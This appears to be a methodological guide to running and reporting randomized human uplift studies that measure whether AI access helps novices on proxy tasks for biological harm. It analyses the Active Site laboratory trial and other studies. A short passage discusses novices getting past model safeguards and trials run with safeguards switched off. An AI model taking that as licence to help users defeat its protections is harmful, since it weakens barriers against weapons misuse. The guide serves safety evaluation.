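# How to run, repeat and report human-subject studies of AI-enabled harm

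## What a human uplift study measures

A human uplift study is an experiment that measures how much access to an AI system changes what people can do. Researchers give the system to some participants and withhold it from others, set everyone the same tasks and compare the results. The method comes from drug trials in medicine, and economists and psychologists have since adopted it. In AI safety, researchers use it mainly to find out whether a model would help someone do serious harm, such as building a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. Nobody can ethically run that test directly, so participants work on proxy tasks, which are safe substitutes for the dangerous ones.

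Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that OpenAI has committed to tracking whether its models give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating biological threats. Counterfactual assistance is help beyond what the person could have found elsewhere. To know whether its model provides such help, a company must also know how far people get without the model.

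### An invented example

Suppose researchers recruit 100 people with no training in a subject and give them a task that beginners find hard. Fifty can use a search engine, and the other fifty can also use an AI system. Five people in the first group succeed (10%) and 10 in the second (20%), so the uplift is 10 percentage points. Researchers often report the same result as a ratio of the two success rates, U, which is 2 here, although this ratio is unstable when hardly anyone succeeds without AI.

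Each group is an arm of the study. The control condition is whatever the comparison arm may use, in this case the search engine, and the share of people who succeed under it (10%) is the baseline rate. The size of the uplift depends heavily on the control condition, so a claim of uplift means little without it. If the first fifty had worked with no tools, perhaps none would have succeeded, and the same AI system would seem to add 20 points. If they had worked with last year's AI model, the new one might seem to add nothing. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed a practitioner who made this point about programming, where people already had autocomplete before the AI assistant Copilot arrived.

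Uplift is also different from danger. In the example, forty of the fifty people with AI still failed. Whether the ten successes are alarming depends on what the task represents and how closely the participants resemble the people who might attempt real harm.

### What other tests leave out

Most safety testing of AI models relies on benchmarks, expert ratings and red teaming. These methods are quicker and cheaper than a trial with human participants, but they do not normally measure what people could have done without the model.

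A benchmark is a fixed set of questions for a model, and the answers are usually marked automatically. METR (2026), an organisation that tests frontier AI models, reports that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model scored higher than 94% of expert virologists on questions about troubleshooting experiments in the experts' own fields. The score did not show whether a beginner with o3 could do laboratory work that they could not do without it. Experts write such questions in technical language, but a beginner may not know what to ask, may not notice a wrong answer, and may lack the manual skill to act on a right one.

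Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, show how much a model's score can differ from the score of a person using it. They gave novices computer-based biology tasks from eight sets of questions relevant to biosecurity. Novices with AI models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets for which expert scores existed. Yet the models working alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting the full benefit of the models' ability. A benchmark alone would have shown neither the uplift nor this shortfall. Some benchmarks include human scores, but those scores compare people with models, and the safety question is what a person can do with a model's help.

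Expert ratings have a similar gap. Vaccaro and colleagues cite a test in which Google asked specialists to judge whether its Gemini models had accurately answered 50 adversarial questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Specialists in such a test can establish that an answer is correct, but their ratings don't show whether a novice could use it or could have found it in a textbook.

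In red teaming, testers try to provoke a model into harmful output. Vaccaro and colleagues observe that the exercise usually stops once the harmful text appears, and that the write-up rarely includes a comparison with what a motivated person could find by ordinary web search. Red teaming is still the better way to find unusual prompts that defeat a model's safeguards, because a trial with a hundred volunteers would be slow and expensive. Vaccaro and colleagues accept this and want uplift studies to be used alongside benchmarks and red teaming.

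### Separating an effect from luck

If the people in the invented example had chosen their own arm, the result would be hard to interpret, because confident computer users might have chosen the AI system and might have done better at the task even without it. A randomized controlled trial avoids this problem by assigning people to arms at random. Skill, motivation and prior knowledge then tend to spread evenly across the arms, and any remaining imbalance is due to chance.

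Luck can still produce a difference between arms, and the p-value helps judge how easily. Fifteen people succeeded in the example. If AI made no difference, the same fifteen would have succeeded in either arm. If the researchers repeatedly split all 100 people at random into two groups of fifty, ten or more of the fifteen would land in the AI arm about 13% of the time, so the p-value is 0.13. It is the probability of a result at least this favourable to AI if AI has no effect. People often misread it as the probability that AI has no effect, which this calculation cannot provide.

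Before the study starts, researchers choose a threshold called alpha, the rate of false positives they will accept when there is no effect. The usual choice is 0.05. A p-value below alpha counts as statistically significant. The example's p-value of 0.13 is not significant, but this does not show that the AI system was useless.

A 95% confidence interval is a range of effect sizes that fit the data reasonably well. If researchers repeated a study many times, about 95% of these intervals would contain the true value. In the example, the interval runs from roughly 4 points worse with AI to 24 points better, so the data are consistent with no uplift and also with uplift more than twice as large as the 10 points observed.

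Power is the probability that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Suppose an AI system doubles the success rate from 10% to 20%. With fifty people in each arm, an alpha of 0.05 and a two-sided test, the trial would find a statistically significant difference less than a third of the time. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a small pilot in which people with no laboratory experience attempted a complex biological procedure, some using only the internet and others also using OpenAI's o1 model. The researchers acknowledged that they lacked the power for statistically significant results, but argued that watching people work with an AI system was valuable in itself.

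Low statistical power matters more in uplift studies than in most research, because a safety team that misses a real effect may clear a dangerous model for release. For this reason, Vaccaro and colleagues hold that a missed effect is worse than a false alarm.

### The Active Site trial

The largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025, under the research organisation Active Site. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Over eight weeks the participants worked, without instruction, on laboratory tasks that together model the production of a virus. The main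 outcome was completion of a core sequence of three tasks, which five people in the internet arm (6.6%) and four in the AI arm (5.2%) achieved. The p-value was 0.759, which means that if AI had no effect, chance would produce an AI arm at least this successful about three times in four. The ratio of the AI arm's completion rate to the internet arm's was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from a large drop in completion with AI to a rise to more than two and a half times the internet-only rate. Hong and colleagues call the trial underpowered, because far fewer people finished than they had expected. The AI arm had the higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks, though no difference was significant in the full group, and Active Site, in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, described the overall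 pattern as a positive trend. The trial therefore does not establish that AI did not help. With nine completions in total, it could hardly have detected anything but a very large effect, and the models it tested are now more than a year old.

This result does not necessarily contradict the fourfold gain that Zhang and colleagues measured, because uplift in answering questions at a screen does not guarantee uplift in keeping a laboratory procedure going for weeks.

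### One word, several meanings

"Uplift" means different things in different documents. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly et al., 2026) collects some of the conflicting uses. Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, use the word for any gain in human performance from access to AI. The UK's AI Security Institute ties uplift studies to harmful tasks that bad actors might carry out. Anthropic similarly focuses on weapons but gives no methodological definition. OpenAI seldom uses the word, and has used it to mean an improvement from one model version to the next, with no human participants involved. In marketing, "uplift modelling" is a statistical technique for identifying the customers most likely to respond to an offer.

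The difference between these uses can change a safety conclusion. A statement that a new model "shows 30% uplift" might mean that people did better with the model than without it, or only that the model scored higher than its predecessor. A model could outscore its predecessor without improving people's performance.

The word "uplift" also presupposes improvement, so Kelly and colleagues prefer "treatment effect", the neutral term from medicine and economics. Paskov and colleagues call "human uplift study" a misnomer because some of these studies find no improvement, but they keep it because people in AI policy have settled on it. Keeping the term seems sensible if it is strictly defined. Uplift here means the change that access to an AI system causes in people's performance on a task, relative to a stated comparison condition. The change may be positive, zero or negative. Because uplift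 is a change in people's performance, a model's own score does not measure it.

### The available guidance

There is no agreed standard for running these studies, only a handful of recent documents with different purposes. Readers should know how much authority each one has.

In a position paper, Vaccaro and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argue that AI developers should measure harmful uplift routinely, and they recommend particular comparison groups, measures and statistical practices. They also reviewed the published studies, many by AI companies, and found small samples, missing control conditions and inconsistent methods. Much of their statistical advice is based on long experience in the behavioural sciences, but their newer proposals have less support. For example, they offer a method for judging how well a safe task predicts performance on a dangerous one,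 but they illustrate it with assumed numbers and do not test it.

The framework by Kelly and colleagues is the most systematic of the documents, with five principles and 33 guidelines. Four of the principles concern kinds of validity. Construct validity is whether the task measures the ability in question. Internal validity is whether access to AI caused the difference between the arms. External validity is whether the result extends to other people, settings and models. Statistical conclusion validity is whether the data are strong enough to support the claim. The fifth principle is transparency, so that outsiders can check the work. The framework covers trials of AI in any field, including education and office work. Kelly and colleagues say that nobody has yet validated it and that it needs expert review and pilot testing before anyone uses it to design studies or inform policy, so for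 now it is best treated as a thorough checklist.

In July and August 2025, Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 of the 53 practitioners they approached. Fourteen worked at institutions in the United States and only one at an AI company, so the companies' unpublished experience is largely missing. The interviews are good evidence of what goes wrong in real studies but weaker evidence about remedies, because the researchers collected proposed solutions without testing them and describe their list as illustrative. RAND published an earlier edition, *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (2026), in a working-paper series whose papers may not have been peer reviewed.

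STREAM, the oldest of the four, is a reporting standard. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) lists 28 criteria for what an AI company should disclose about its tests of chemical and biological capabilities, revised after comments from 23 outside experts. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three companies' model reports from spring 2025 with these criteria. STREAM is designed for benchmarks, and McCaslin and colleagues warn that meeting it is not sufficient for an uplift study. They give only provisional recommendations for such studies, in an appendix. STREAM also covers only disclosure, so a company could comply by fully reporting a badly designed test.

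These sources are not wholly independent, because the field is small. Two of the researchers behind the Active Site trial also worked on the interview study, and another is an author of STREAM. Their recommendations also sometimes differ. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend an alpha of 0.05, whereas Kelly and colleagues recommend 0.005 for any novel claim about the effects of AI. A trial that found uplift with a p-value of 0.02 would be significant only under the first threshold.

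## Choosing the question, the comparison groups and the tasks

People usually commission an uplift study to help them make a decision. A company may be deciding whether to release a model, whether its safeguards are strong enough, or whether to publish the model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run it on their own machines and remove its safeguards. These decisions call for different comparisons, so it makes sense to identify the decision before designing the study.

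*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends choosing one primary outcome in advance, matching it to the decision the trial is meant to inform, and writing down a theory of change, meaning the steps by which AI access is expected to alter the result. For a laboratory task, the novice must ask a useful question, the model must answer correctly, and the novice must then recognise that the answer is correct and carry it out by hand. If the trial finds no uplift, the team can check these steps to look for the one that failed.

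### Uplift now and uplift later

One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that people often conflate two questions: how well people can use a model for a task now, and how well they would do if a company launched the model and people became much better at using AI over the next few years. Safety decisions often depend on the second question, particularly for open-weight models, which a company cannot recall once people have downloaded them. Another practitioner expected a complete newcomer to generative AI to show little uplift, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning to use it.

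To measure current uplift, researchers can recruit people with ordinary experience of AI, give them the product as sold and offer little instruction. To estimate future uplift, they have to give participants weeks of practice or coaching, or recruit people who already use AI expertly but know nothing about the subject. Vaccaro and colleagues list other factors that could raise uplift: software that gives the model tools or breaks the job into steps, more computing time per answer, extra training of the model on the subject, and repeated use. They advise researchers to specify these factors in advance and vary them where possible. A trial could, for example, randomly assign some of its AI users to extra training and so estimate both current and future uplift, though it would need more participants. The estimate of future uplift would still be partly a forecast, because nobody knows what skilled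 use will look like in three years.

The Active Site trial falls between the two. All participants took a four-hour course in using language models before randomization, so the course cannot explain any difference between the arms. Hong and colleagues found that people in the AI arm could get step-by-step instructions for growing cells but struggled with the cloning task, for which the models often produced incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong reagents. The results therefore apply to novices with half a day's training in AI, and much less to someone with a year's practice using the same models.

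### Human alone, AI alone and both together

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend at least three conditions. In the first, people work without AI but with the search engines, documents and software they would normally have. In the second, the model attempts the same tasks by itself. In the third, people work with the model through the interface they would use in real life.

Comparing people alone with people using AI measures the uplift, and comparing the model alone with people using it shows what the person contributes. Vaccaro and colleagues call it synergy when the combination beats both the person alone and the model alone. They measure it by dividing the combined score by the better of the two separate scores. Suppose people alone score 10%, the model alone 50% and the two together 30%. The uplift ratio is 3 (30/10), but the synergy ratio is 0.6 (30/50). People did much better with the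 model than without it, but they would have scored higher still by submitting its answers unchanged. In a safety study, a gap like this is a warning, because users could close it by learning to use the model better, even if the model stayed the same. If the combined score had been 50%, participants might simply have been passing on the model's output.

The remaining comparison, between people alone and the model alone, helps explain a null result. If the model does worse than unaided people, it is unsurprising that it didn't help them. If it does much better and there is still no uplift, the problem is probably in how knowledge passes from the model to the person.

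The AI-alone condition needs no participants and costs little, but it is easy to run badly. A single prompt without tools may understate what the model can do, and researchers need a rule for scoring refusals. The condition is also impossible for many physical tasks, because a language model cannot handle lab equipment such as a pipette. The Active Site trial, for example, had only two arms, both with human participants.

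### The study of novices on computer-based biology tasks

Zhang and colleagues collected data on all three conditions and added scores from experts on some tasks. They recruited 57 novices in two cohorts. One cohort had ten people, mostly with backgrounds in the humanities and social sciences, who answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between working with only the internet and working with AI. The other had 47 people with scientific or technical backgrounds who could program, and each typically did one long coding task in one condition. Time limits across the eight sets of questions ranged from 90 minutes to 13 hours per task.

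Participants working with AI could consult several models and compare the answers. The models included o3 and o4-mini from OpenAI, Gemini 2.5 Pro from Google and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Anthropic. The researchers added Claude Opus 4 halfway through, when Anthropic released it, but only 11% of participants used it. Controls could search the web but had to avoid Google's AI summaries.

The fourfold gain in accuracy that Zhang and colleagues report is more exactly 4.16, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. This is probably an odds ratio, which is how the main text labels the interval, because the accuracies they give, about 5% without AI and over 17% with it, do not quite fit a plain ratio of 4.16. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Starting from 5% accuracy, an odds ratio of 4.16 leads to 18%, whereas multiplying 5% by 4.16 gives 21%. The plain ratio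 of accuracies is therefore nearer 3.5, which is still a large effect. Anyone comparing the result with uplift ratios from other studies should use this lower figure.

The effect varied widely between question sets. On questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, novices with AI scored 27.7% and controls 5.1%. AI gave no uplift on a long virology design exercise, where novices with AI scored 53.4% and controls 58.2%. Zhang and colleagues gave both groups the research paper that described the central method, and they suspect that this removed most of what AI could have added. Anything given to both groups becomes part of the control condition, and this paper may have been the hardest thing for participants to find. The researchers also mistakenly left a required section out of the participants' instructions.

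The models sometimes scored much higher than the novices using them. On a test of molecular biology, the models scored 49.2% and the assisted novices 25.3%, so novices could have nearly doubled their score by copying the models' answers. On LAB-Bench, a set of practical biology questions, the figures were 60.5% and 42.2%. Zhang and colleagues found that participants who deferred more to the models tended to do better. This is only a correlation, but it suggests the missing skill may be easy to acquire.

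The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, on which assisted novices scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. This is weak evidence of synergy because some participants found the full questions online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on that set early.

Two other features of the design limit the conclusions. Experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question on the multiple-choice sets, while novices had up to 90, so the finding that assisted novices beat experts partly reflects extra time. The planned allocation of questions also implies that the ten people in the first cohort supplied nearly 400 answers between them, so the study covers a wide range of questions but relies on very few people for most of them.

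### Choosing the control

The control condition should represent what people would use if the decision went the other way. If a company withheld its new model, a would-be attacker might still have more than a search engine.

Suppose 10% of novices succeed at a task with the internet alone, 17% with an open-weight model that anyone can download, and 20% with a company's new model. The new model adds 10 percentage points over the internet alone and 3 over the open-weight model. A government that wants to know how much danger AI adds in total needs the first figure. A company that wants to know what its own release would add has good reason to look at the second, provided that the people of concern can get the open-weight model and would know how to run it.

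When the decision is about an upgrade, the natural control is an earlier model. Vaccaro and colleagues list uplift ratios that Anthropic published for three of its models on a task about planning how to acquire biological weapons: 2.5 for Claude Opus 4, 1.7 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 1.5 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If all three ratios share one control group, they suggest that people using Opus 4 would do about 1.7 times as well as people using 3.7 Sonnet (2.5 divided by 1.5). This estimate is rough because only the ratio for Opus 4 was statistically significant.

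If studies compare each model only with its predecessor or its rivals, the comparison point drifts over the years, and every step can look small while the total grows. An internet-only arm provides a fixed reference, but it becomes less realistic as AI spreads into ordinary software, and keeping AI out of it takes work. Where the budget allows, I would include both an internet-only arm and one arm that matches the decision, to answer both questions in the same trial.

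The arms should also differ only in access to AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* suggests giving controls a placeholder interface with the same layout and the AI features switched off. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), an experiment on fraction problems, the researchers gave the AI group an assistant in a sidebar and later removed it. The control group also had a sidebar, containing worked solutions that everyone had already seen, and lost it at the same moment. Because both groups lost a sidebar, that disruption could not explain a difference between them.

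### Safeguards on or off

Developers of commercial models train them to refuse some requests, and many add classifiers, separate programs that screen conversations for dangerous content. With these safeguards on, a trial measures what an ordinary user can get from the product. Turning them off lets the trial estimate what someone could get after defeating them or stealing the model's weights. If the trial is meant to inform a decision about the safeguards themselves, it needs one group with safeguards and one without, because the difference between their results shows how much the safeguards prevent.

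Hong and colleagues used models without safety classifiers in the Active Site trial, so blocked conversations cannot explain the low completion rate in the AI arm. The models may still have refused some requests because of their training.

Zhang and colleagues left the safeguards on and report that 89.6% of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past them. That figure comes from AI annotators who labelled the participants' written comments, so it measures an absence of complaints. The labels also look unreliable, because the annotators recorded a model refusal for 24.7% of participants with AI and 22.1% of those without it, who should have had no model to use. The result is a reason to doubt that safeguards stop determined novices, but it can't replace a trial that compares safeguards on with safeguards off.

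### The same people or different people

Each person works in one condition in a between-participant design and in both conditions in a within-participant design, or crossover, where researchers compare each person's results across the two. Of the nine published evaluations that Vaccaro and colleagues list, seven used a between-participant design, one used a within-participant design, and one had an undisclosed design.

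A crossover needs fewer participants because differences in ability between people largely cancel out. If participants' scores in the two conditions have a correlation of 0.5, a crossover with 25 people can be as precise as a between-participant trial with 100. This assumes that the first session does not affect the second, but it often does.

Suppose people score 40 points on a first task without AI, AI adds 5 points, and practice adds 10 points to their score on the second task. If everyone works without AI first, the scores are 40 and 55, and AI appears to add 15. The usual remedy is counterbalancing, in which half the participants take the conditions in the opposite order. That half scores 45 with AI and then 50 without it. Across both halves, the average scores are 50 with AI and 45 without, which gives the correct effect of 5.

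Counterbalancing fails when there is carryover, meaning that working with AI changes how people later work without it. If what people learn from the AI adds 4 points to their later unaided score, the estimated effect falls from 5 points to 3. If they come to rely on the AI and lose 4 points without it, the estimate rises to 7. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* reports such a loss. People who had used an assistant did worse once the researchers removed it than people who had never had one.

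Researchers have several ways of limiting the problem:

- They can vary the tasks as well as the order. In *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (2026), each participant did one programming task with AI and a different one without it. Four sequences covered every combination of task and order, so no one repeated a task.
- They can analyse first attempts separately, since nothing has carried over to them. The researchers behind *Towards Effective Human-in-the-Loop Assistive AI Agents* (2025) had 12 people do the same physical task three times, unassisted, with paper instructions and with an AI agent, in all six possible orders. They considered first and repeated attempts in the analysis, but 12 people provide only about four first attempts per condition.
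- They can leave a gap between sessions. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), participants waited 28 days. A test for carryover found none (p = 0.554), though a study of that size could miss a modest effect. The wait was also expensive: of the 68 people who enrolled, 17 did not return.

For long practical tasks, it is safer to put different people in each arm than to use a crossover. A month may be long enough for participants to forget a set of medical images, but not how to carry out a laboratory procedure, and studies of harmful capability usually test skills of that kind. Crossovers suit short questions with little content in common. Even then, biology that participants learned from AI on one question could help them on the next one without it, making the uplift look smaller than it was. This could have happened with the ten people who alternated in the study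 by Zhang and colleagues.

### Choosing proxy tasks

A proxy task should require the same abilities as the dangerous task it replaces. In the Active Site trial, the tasks covered handling liquids, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring genetic material. Participants received only a goal for each task and had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. Written instructions would have made the tasks easier to complete, but a real novice would have to work out what to do, and AI might help with that. Each task had an intermediate milestone so that the researchers could record partial progress.

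Even a realistic set of tasks represents only one route to harm. One practitioner whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed warned that finding no uplift on one route does not rule out uplift on routes that nobody studied. An attacker can choose among routes and needs only one that works, so finding substantial uplift on a single complete route is cause for concern by itself.

A route may require every step to succeed, so uplift on one step may not help people complete it. If AI doubles the success rate on an easy step and does nothing for the hardest one, the number of people who reach the end may hardly change. Researchers should therefore state which route their tasks represent, which steps they left out and whether those steps are likely to be the hard ones. The Active Site participants, for example, worked in a fully equipped laboratory, so the trial did not test whether AI would help someone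 set one up.

### Testing the similarity formula

Researchers mostly rely on expert judgement to decide whether a proxy is close enough to the real thing. Vaccaro and colleagues propose to put a number on it. They describe each task by 18 ratings between 0 and 1: four for the thinking involved, six for fields of knowledge, four for resources and four for risk. Each feature also has a weight, which reflects its importance. If p and t are the ratings of the proxy and the target, and w is the weight, the similarity S is:

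S = Σ(w × p × t) ÷ [Σ(w × p) × Σ(w × t)]

Σ means "add up over all 18 features". In their worked example, the proxy task is to design a way to make a harmless protein, and the target task is to plan how to acquire biological materials that have both peaceful and harmful uses. They report a similarity of 0.78 but do not list the biosecurity weights they used.

Applying the formula to the published ratings shows that S depends on the scale of the weights, even when all 18 features are treated as equally important. With every weight set to 1, the products add up to 5.42, the proxy's ratings to 9 and the target's to 10, so S is 5.42 ÷ 90, or about 0.06, which makes the tasks look unrelated. With every weight set to 1/18, so that the weights add up to 1, S is about 1.08, which makes the tasks look more than identical. S changes because the weights appear once above the division sign and twice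 below it, so making all the weights ten times larger makes S ten times smaller. Equal weights of about 0.077 would reproduce the published 0.78.

The index also has no fixed maximum. With weights of 1/18, the similarity of the proxy with itself is 1.22, and that of the target with itself is 1.18. Cosine similarity, a standard measure, avoids both faults by dividing instead by the square root of Σ(w × p²) × Σ(w × t²). It gives 1 for identical tasks and, with any equal weights, 0.90 for this pair. It still cannot be used to tell which features matter. The two tasks have almost the same profile on the first 14 features but differ sharply on the four risk features, and nobody has measured whether those four affect uplift.

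The next step converts similarity into the probability that a proxy is valid:

P(valid) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(0.75 + 1.59 × S))

The formula gives the published 88% at a similarity of 0.78, but 70% at 0.06 and 92% at 1.08, so the arbitrary size of the weights moves the result by 22 points. It gives 68% at zero similarity, so even a task with nothing in common with the target would count as a probably valid proxy. Because 0.75 and 1.59 are assumed values, the 88% is not evidence about any actual proxy.

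They also set two different standards for a proxy's validity. In the main text, a proxy should predict performance on similar tasks with an R² above 0.25, where R² is the share of the variation that the prediction explains. In the appendix, uplift on the proxy should have a correlation of at least 0.25 with uplift on the target. With a single predictor, R² is the square of the correlation, so the first standard amounts to a correlation of 0.5, and the second to an R² of about 0.06. A proxy that explained 10% of the variation would meet only the appendix's standard.

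Even with a better formula, the main obstacle would remain, because the validation procedure in the appendix requires researchers to measure uplift on the target task. For the most dangerous tasks, researchers use a proxy to avoid running that experiment. The main text offers a partial solution, in which researchers check whether a proxy predicts results on other safe tasks and then extend the finding to the dangerous one. The check is feasible and worth doing, but extending the finding remains a judgement that no study has yet tested.

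For now, the list of features is more useful than the index. A team can go through it with specialists and write down where the proxy and the target differ and whether each difference would make AI more or less helpful. A practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested asking experts and decision-makers, before the study begins, how good the proxy is, and recording what they think different results would imply. Their answers are more useful at that stage because the results can't yet influence them.

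## Sampling participants

Researchers running an uplift study cannot recruit would-be bioterrorists, so they test students, professionals or laboratory employees instead. The people whose behaviour matters to the decision are the target population, and the volunteers who represent them are a proxy population. Paskov and colleagues note that the two differ in motives, incentives and constraints, and that the result depends on how well the study reproduces the ones that matter. Seven of the 16 studies they discussed with practitioners tried in some way to assess worst-case misuse. The studies mostly recruited whoever the researchers could reach through partner organisations, social media or direct approaches.

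Researchers also use substitutes when the right participants exist but cost too much. For example, one practitioner studying legal work recruited law students instead of practising lawyers. Law students may be fair substitutes on some tasks, but readers need to know about the substitution to judge the result.

### Describing the target population

The word "novice" is too vague to define a study population. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends that researchers define their population by expertise in the subject and by AI literacy (skill in getting useful work from AI systems). For studies of harm, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* recommends writing a short account of the imagined actor, including motives and resources. The time available and whether the actor works alone also matter. In that study, ten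 employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory stood in for the actor.

| Dimension | What to specify | Active Site trial |
|---|---|---|
| Domain skill | Education and hands-on experience in the subject | At most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience |
| AI literacy | Past use of AI and skill in using it | Mixed experience, plus a four-hour course for everyone |
| Motivation | What the person gains by succeeding | Hourly pay and a bonus |
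| Time | Total hours and over how long | Up to 156 hours in eight weeks, with no study outside sessions |
| Resources | Money, equipment and materials | A fully equipped laboratory with a stocked inventory |
| Collaboration | Alone, in a team or with outside advice | Alone, with email and messaging blocked |

These choices affect the rest of the design. If the imagined actor is a lone amateur with little money, for example, a task that needs expensive software does not represent the threat. A small group may be a more realistic threat than one person, and Vaccaro and colleagues allow for teams in their recommended conditions. Teams cost more to study, however, because each team succeeds or fails as a unit, so 150 people in teams of three produce only 50 results.

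### Eligibility and screening

Written eligibility rules let researchers decide which applicants fit the description. Hong and colleagues advertised around Boston through universities, social media, recruitment platforms and community events. They accepted adults who could attend the whole trial, read English well enough to follow written instructions, and had no more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant techniques. They excluded anyone who could not complete safety training or who refused to be randomized or to follow the laboratory's rules.

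Practical requirements shape a sample as much as formal rules do. The trial ran for four hours a day, five days a week, through the summer, which suits students better than people with full-time jobs. This probably helps explain why 81% of participants were undergraduates. Half came from biological subjects and about a third from other scientific and technical fields. Many of these novices were therefore new to laboratory work but not to biology, and someone without a scientific education might have done worse in either arm.

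Measuring prior skill is better than inferring it from a CV. Hong and colleagues used a 30-point survey of biology experience, on which 84% of participants scored 10 or less. But people with the same experience can differ greatly in ability, which a short practical or written test would show. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends such tests, along with checks on language, attention and equipment. Researchers should set the pass marks in advance and report how many people each test or check excluded.

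Testing applicants takes staff time and may teach them something about the task. Each additional screening step also removes some less patient applicants. That may be acceptable in a study of determined actors, but it would distort a study of what the general public can do.

### Stratifying before randomization

Randomization balances the arms on average, but the arms of a single trial can still be unbalanced by chance. Suppose 40 of 150 participants are skilled AI users, and the researchers split all 150 at random into two arms of 75. About one time in ten, one arm will get at least 25 of the skilled users and the other at most 15. Researchers can prevent this by stratifying, which means sorting people into groups, such as skilled and unskilled AI users, and then randomizing within each group.

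For trials with fewer than 500 people, the same guidelines recommend measuring AI literacy and subject expertise, grouping participants by the results, and then randomizing in blocks within each group. A block is a small batch with a fixed number of places in each arm, which keeps the arms even in size. The number of groups has to stay small. Two levels of expertise, two levels of AI literacy and two session times make eight groups, averaging about 19 people each in a trial of 150.

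Hong and colleagues stratified only by morning or afternoon session, so that each arm would have enough workstations. They collected their baseline surveys at the fifth session, too late to use the answers for stratification. By then, participants also knew their arm and had worked in it for several days, which could have affected their answers about AI. The arms were still similar on most measures. One difference was that 12 people in the AI arm and three in the internet arm had a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification, but chance usually produces a few such gaps when so many characteristics are compared. The researchers could have run the survey on the day of the AI course, before randomization, with almost no extra effort.

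### Incentives and retention

An attacker wants the attempt to work, but a volunteer paid by the hour earns the same whether or not it does. Hong and colleagues paid participants by the hour and added a bonus for completing the protocol, which seems to have rewarded staying to the end more than succeeding. Paying for success would better imitate an attacker's motivation.

Success bonuses can be cheap when a task is very hard, because few participants earn them. At an assumed wage of $20 an hour, paying participants for the Active Site trial's roughly 22,600 hours of attendance would cost about $450,000. A $5,000 bonus for each of the nine people who completed the core tasks would add $45,000. Even if the bonus had doubled the number of finishers, the total would have been $90,000, a modest part of the budget.

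The main drawback is that a prize also gives people in the control arm a reason to cheat by using AI, as Paskov and colleagues warn. Success bonuses therefore need tighter monitoring, which adds to the cost. A distant prize may also discourage people who see no chance of winning it, so it makes sense to add smaller payments for intermediate milestones. Both arms should receive the same terms. For laboratory studies, an ethics board may also want assurance that the payment is too small to tempt people to ignore safety rules.

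Keeping people for eight weeks is difficult, even with pay. In the Active Site trial, 128 of the 153 participants met the requirement to attend at least 35 of the 39 sessions. The other 25, 12 in the internet arm and 13 in the AI arm, left early or missed too many sessions, but the main analysis still counted them. The similar numbers are reassuring, although the people lost from one arm could still have differed from those lost from the other.

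Researchers can reduce dropout after randomization by holding a paid trial week first, so that people who dislike the routine leave before they are assigned to an arm. The people who stay are more persistent than the applicants as a whole, which is an advantage in a study of determined actors.

### What the Active Site sample can say about a determined actor

Hong and colleagues caution that their results may not be a suitable estimate of worst-case risk, partly because people will become better at using AI and developers will build better tools around the models. The participants' situation also differed from a determined actor's in ways unrelated to AI. They had at most 156 hours, just under four weeks of full-time work, and could not study at home or ask anyone for help. But they had a ready-made laboratory and did not need to hide what they were doing.

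A determined person would probably succeed more often than these volunteers, with or without AI. Determination changes the uplift only if it helps one arm more than the other. It could shrink the uplift, because a persistent person may eventually find on the internet what the model supplies at once, or increase it, because that person may also learn to catch the model's mistakes. On the cell-growing task, the AI arm succeeded about six days sooner, which matters less to someone without a deadline.

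The sample therefore supports a fairly narrow claim about educated novices with free half-days, little training in AI and a good laboratory. It does not set an upper limit on how much AI could help a determined actor. Five people completed the core tasks with only the internet, so lack of experience is not an absolute barrier. However, those tasks were separate and partly simplified, and completing them is much less than completing a real-world project.

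### The dispute over AI literacy

Practitioners disagree about how to handle differences in participants' AI literacy. Among those Paskov and colleagues interviewed, some filtered applicants by proficiency, some trained everyone, and others stratified by experience or adjusted for skill in the analysis. The sampling options are to take people as they are, train them or select those who are already skilled.

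Recruiting people with whatever AI skill they already have makes a study more realistic. If the decision concerns what ordinary novices could do with a model this month, the estimate should reflect their clumsiness with AI. Recruitment is also cheapest this way, but the estimate goes out of date as people learn to use AI better.

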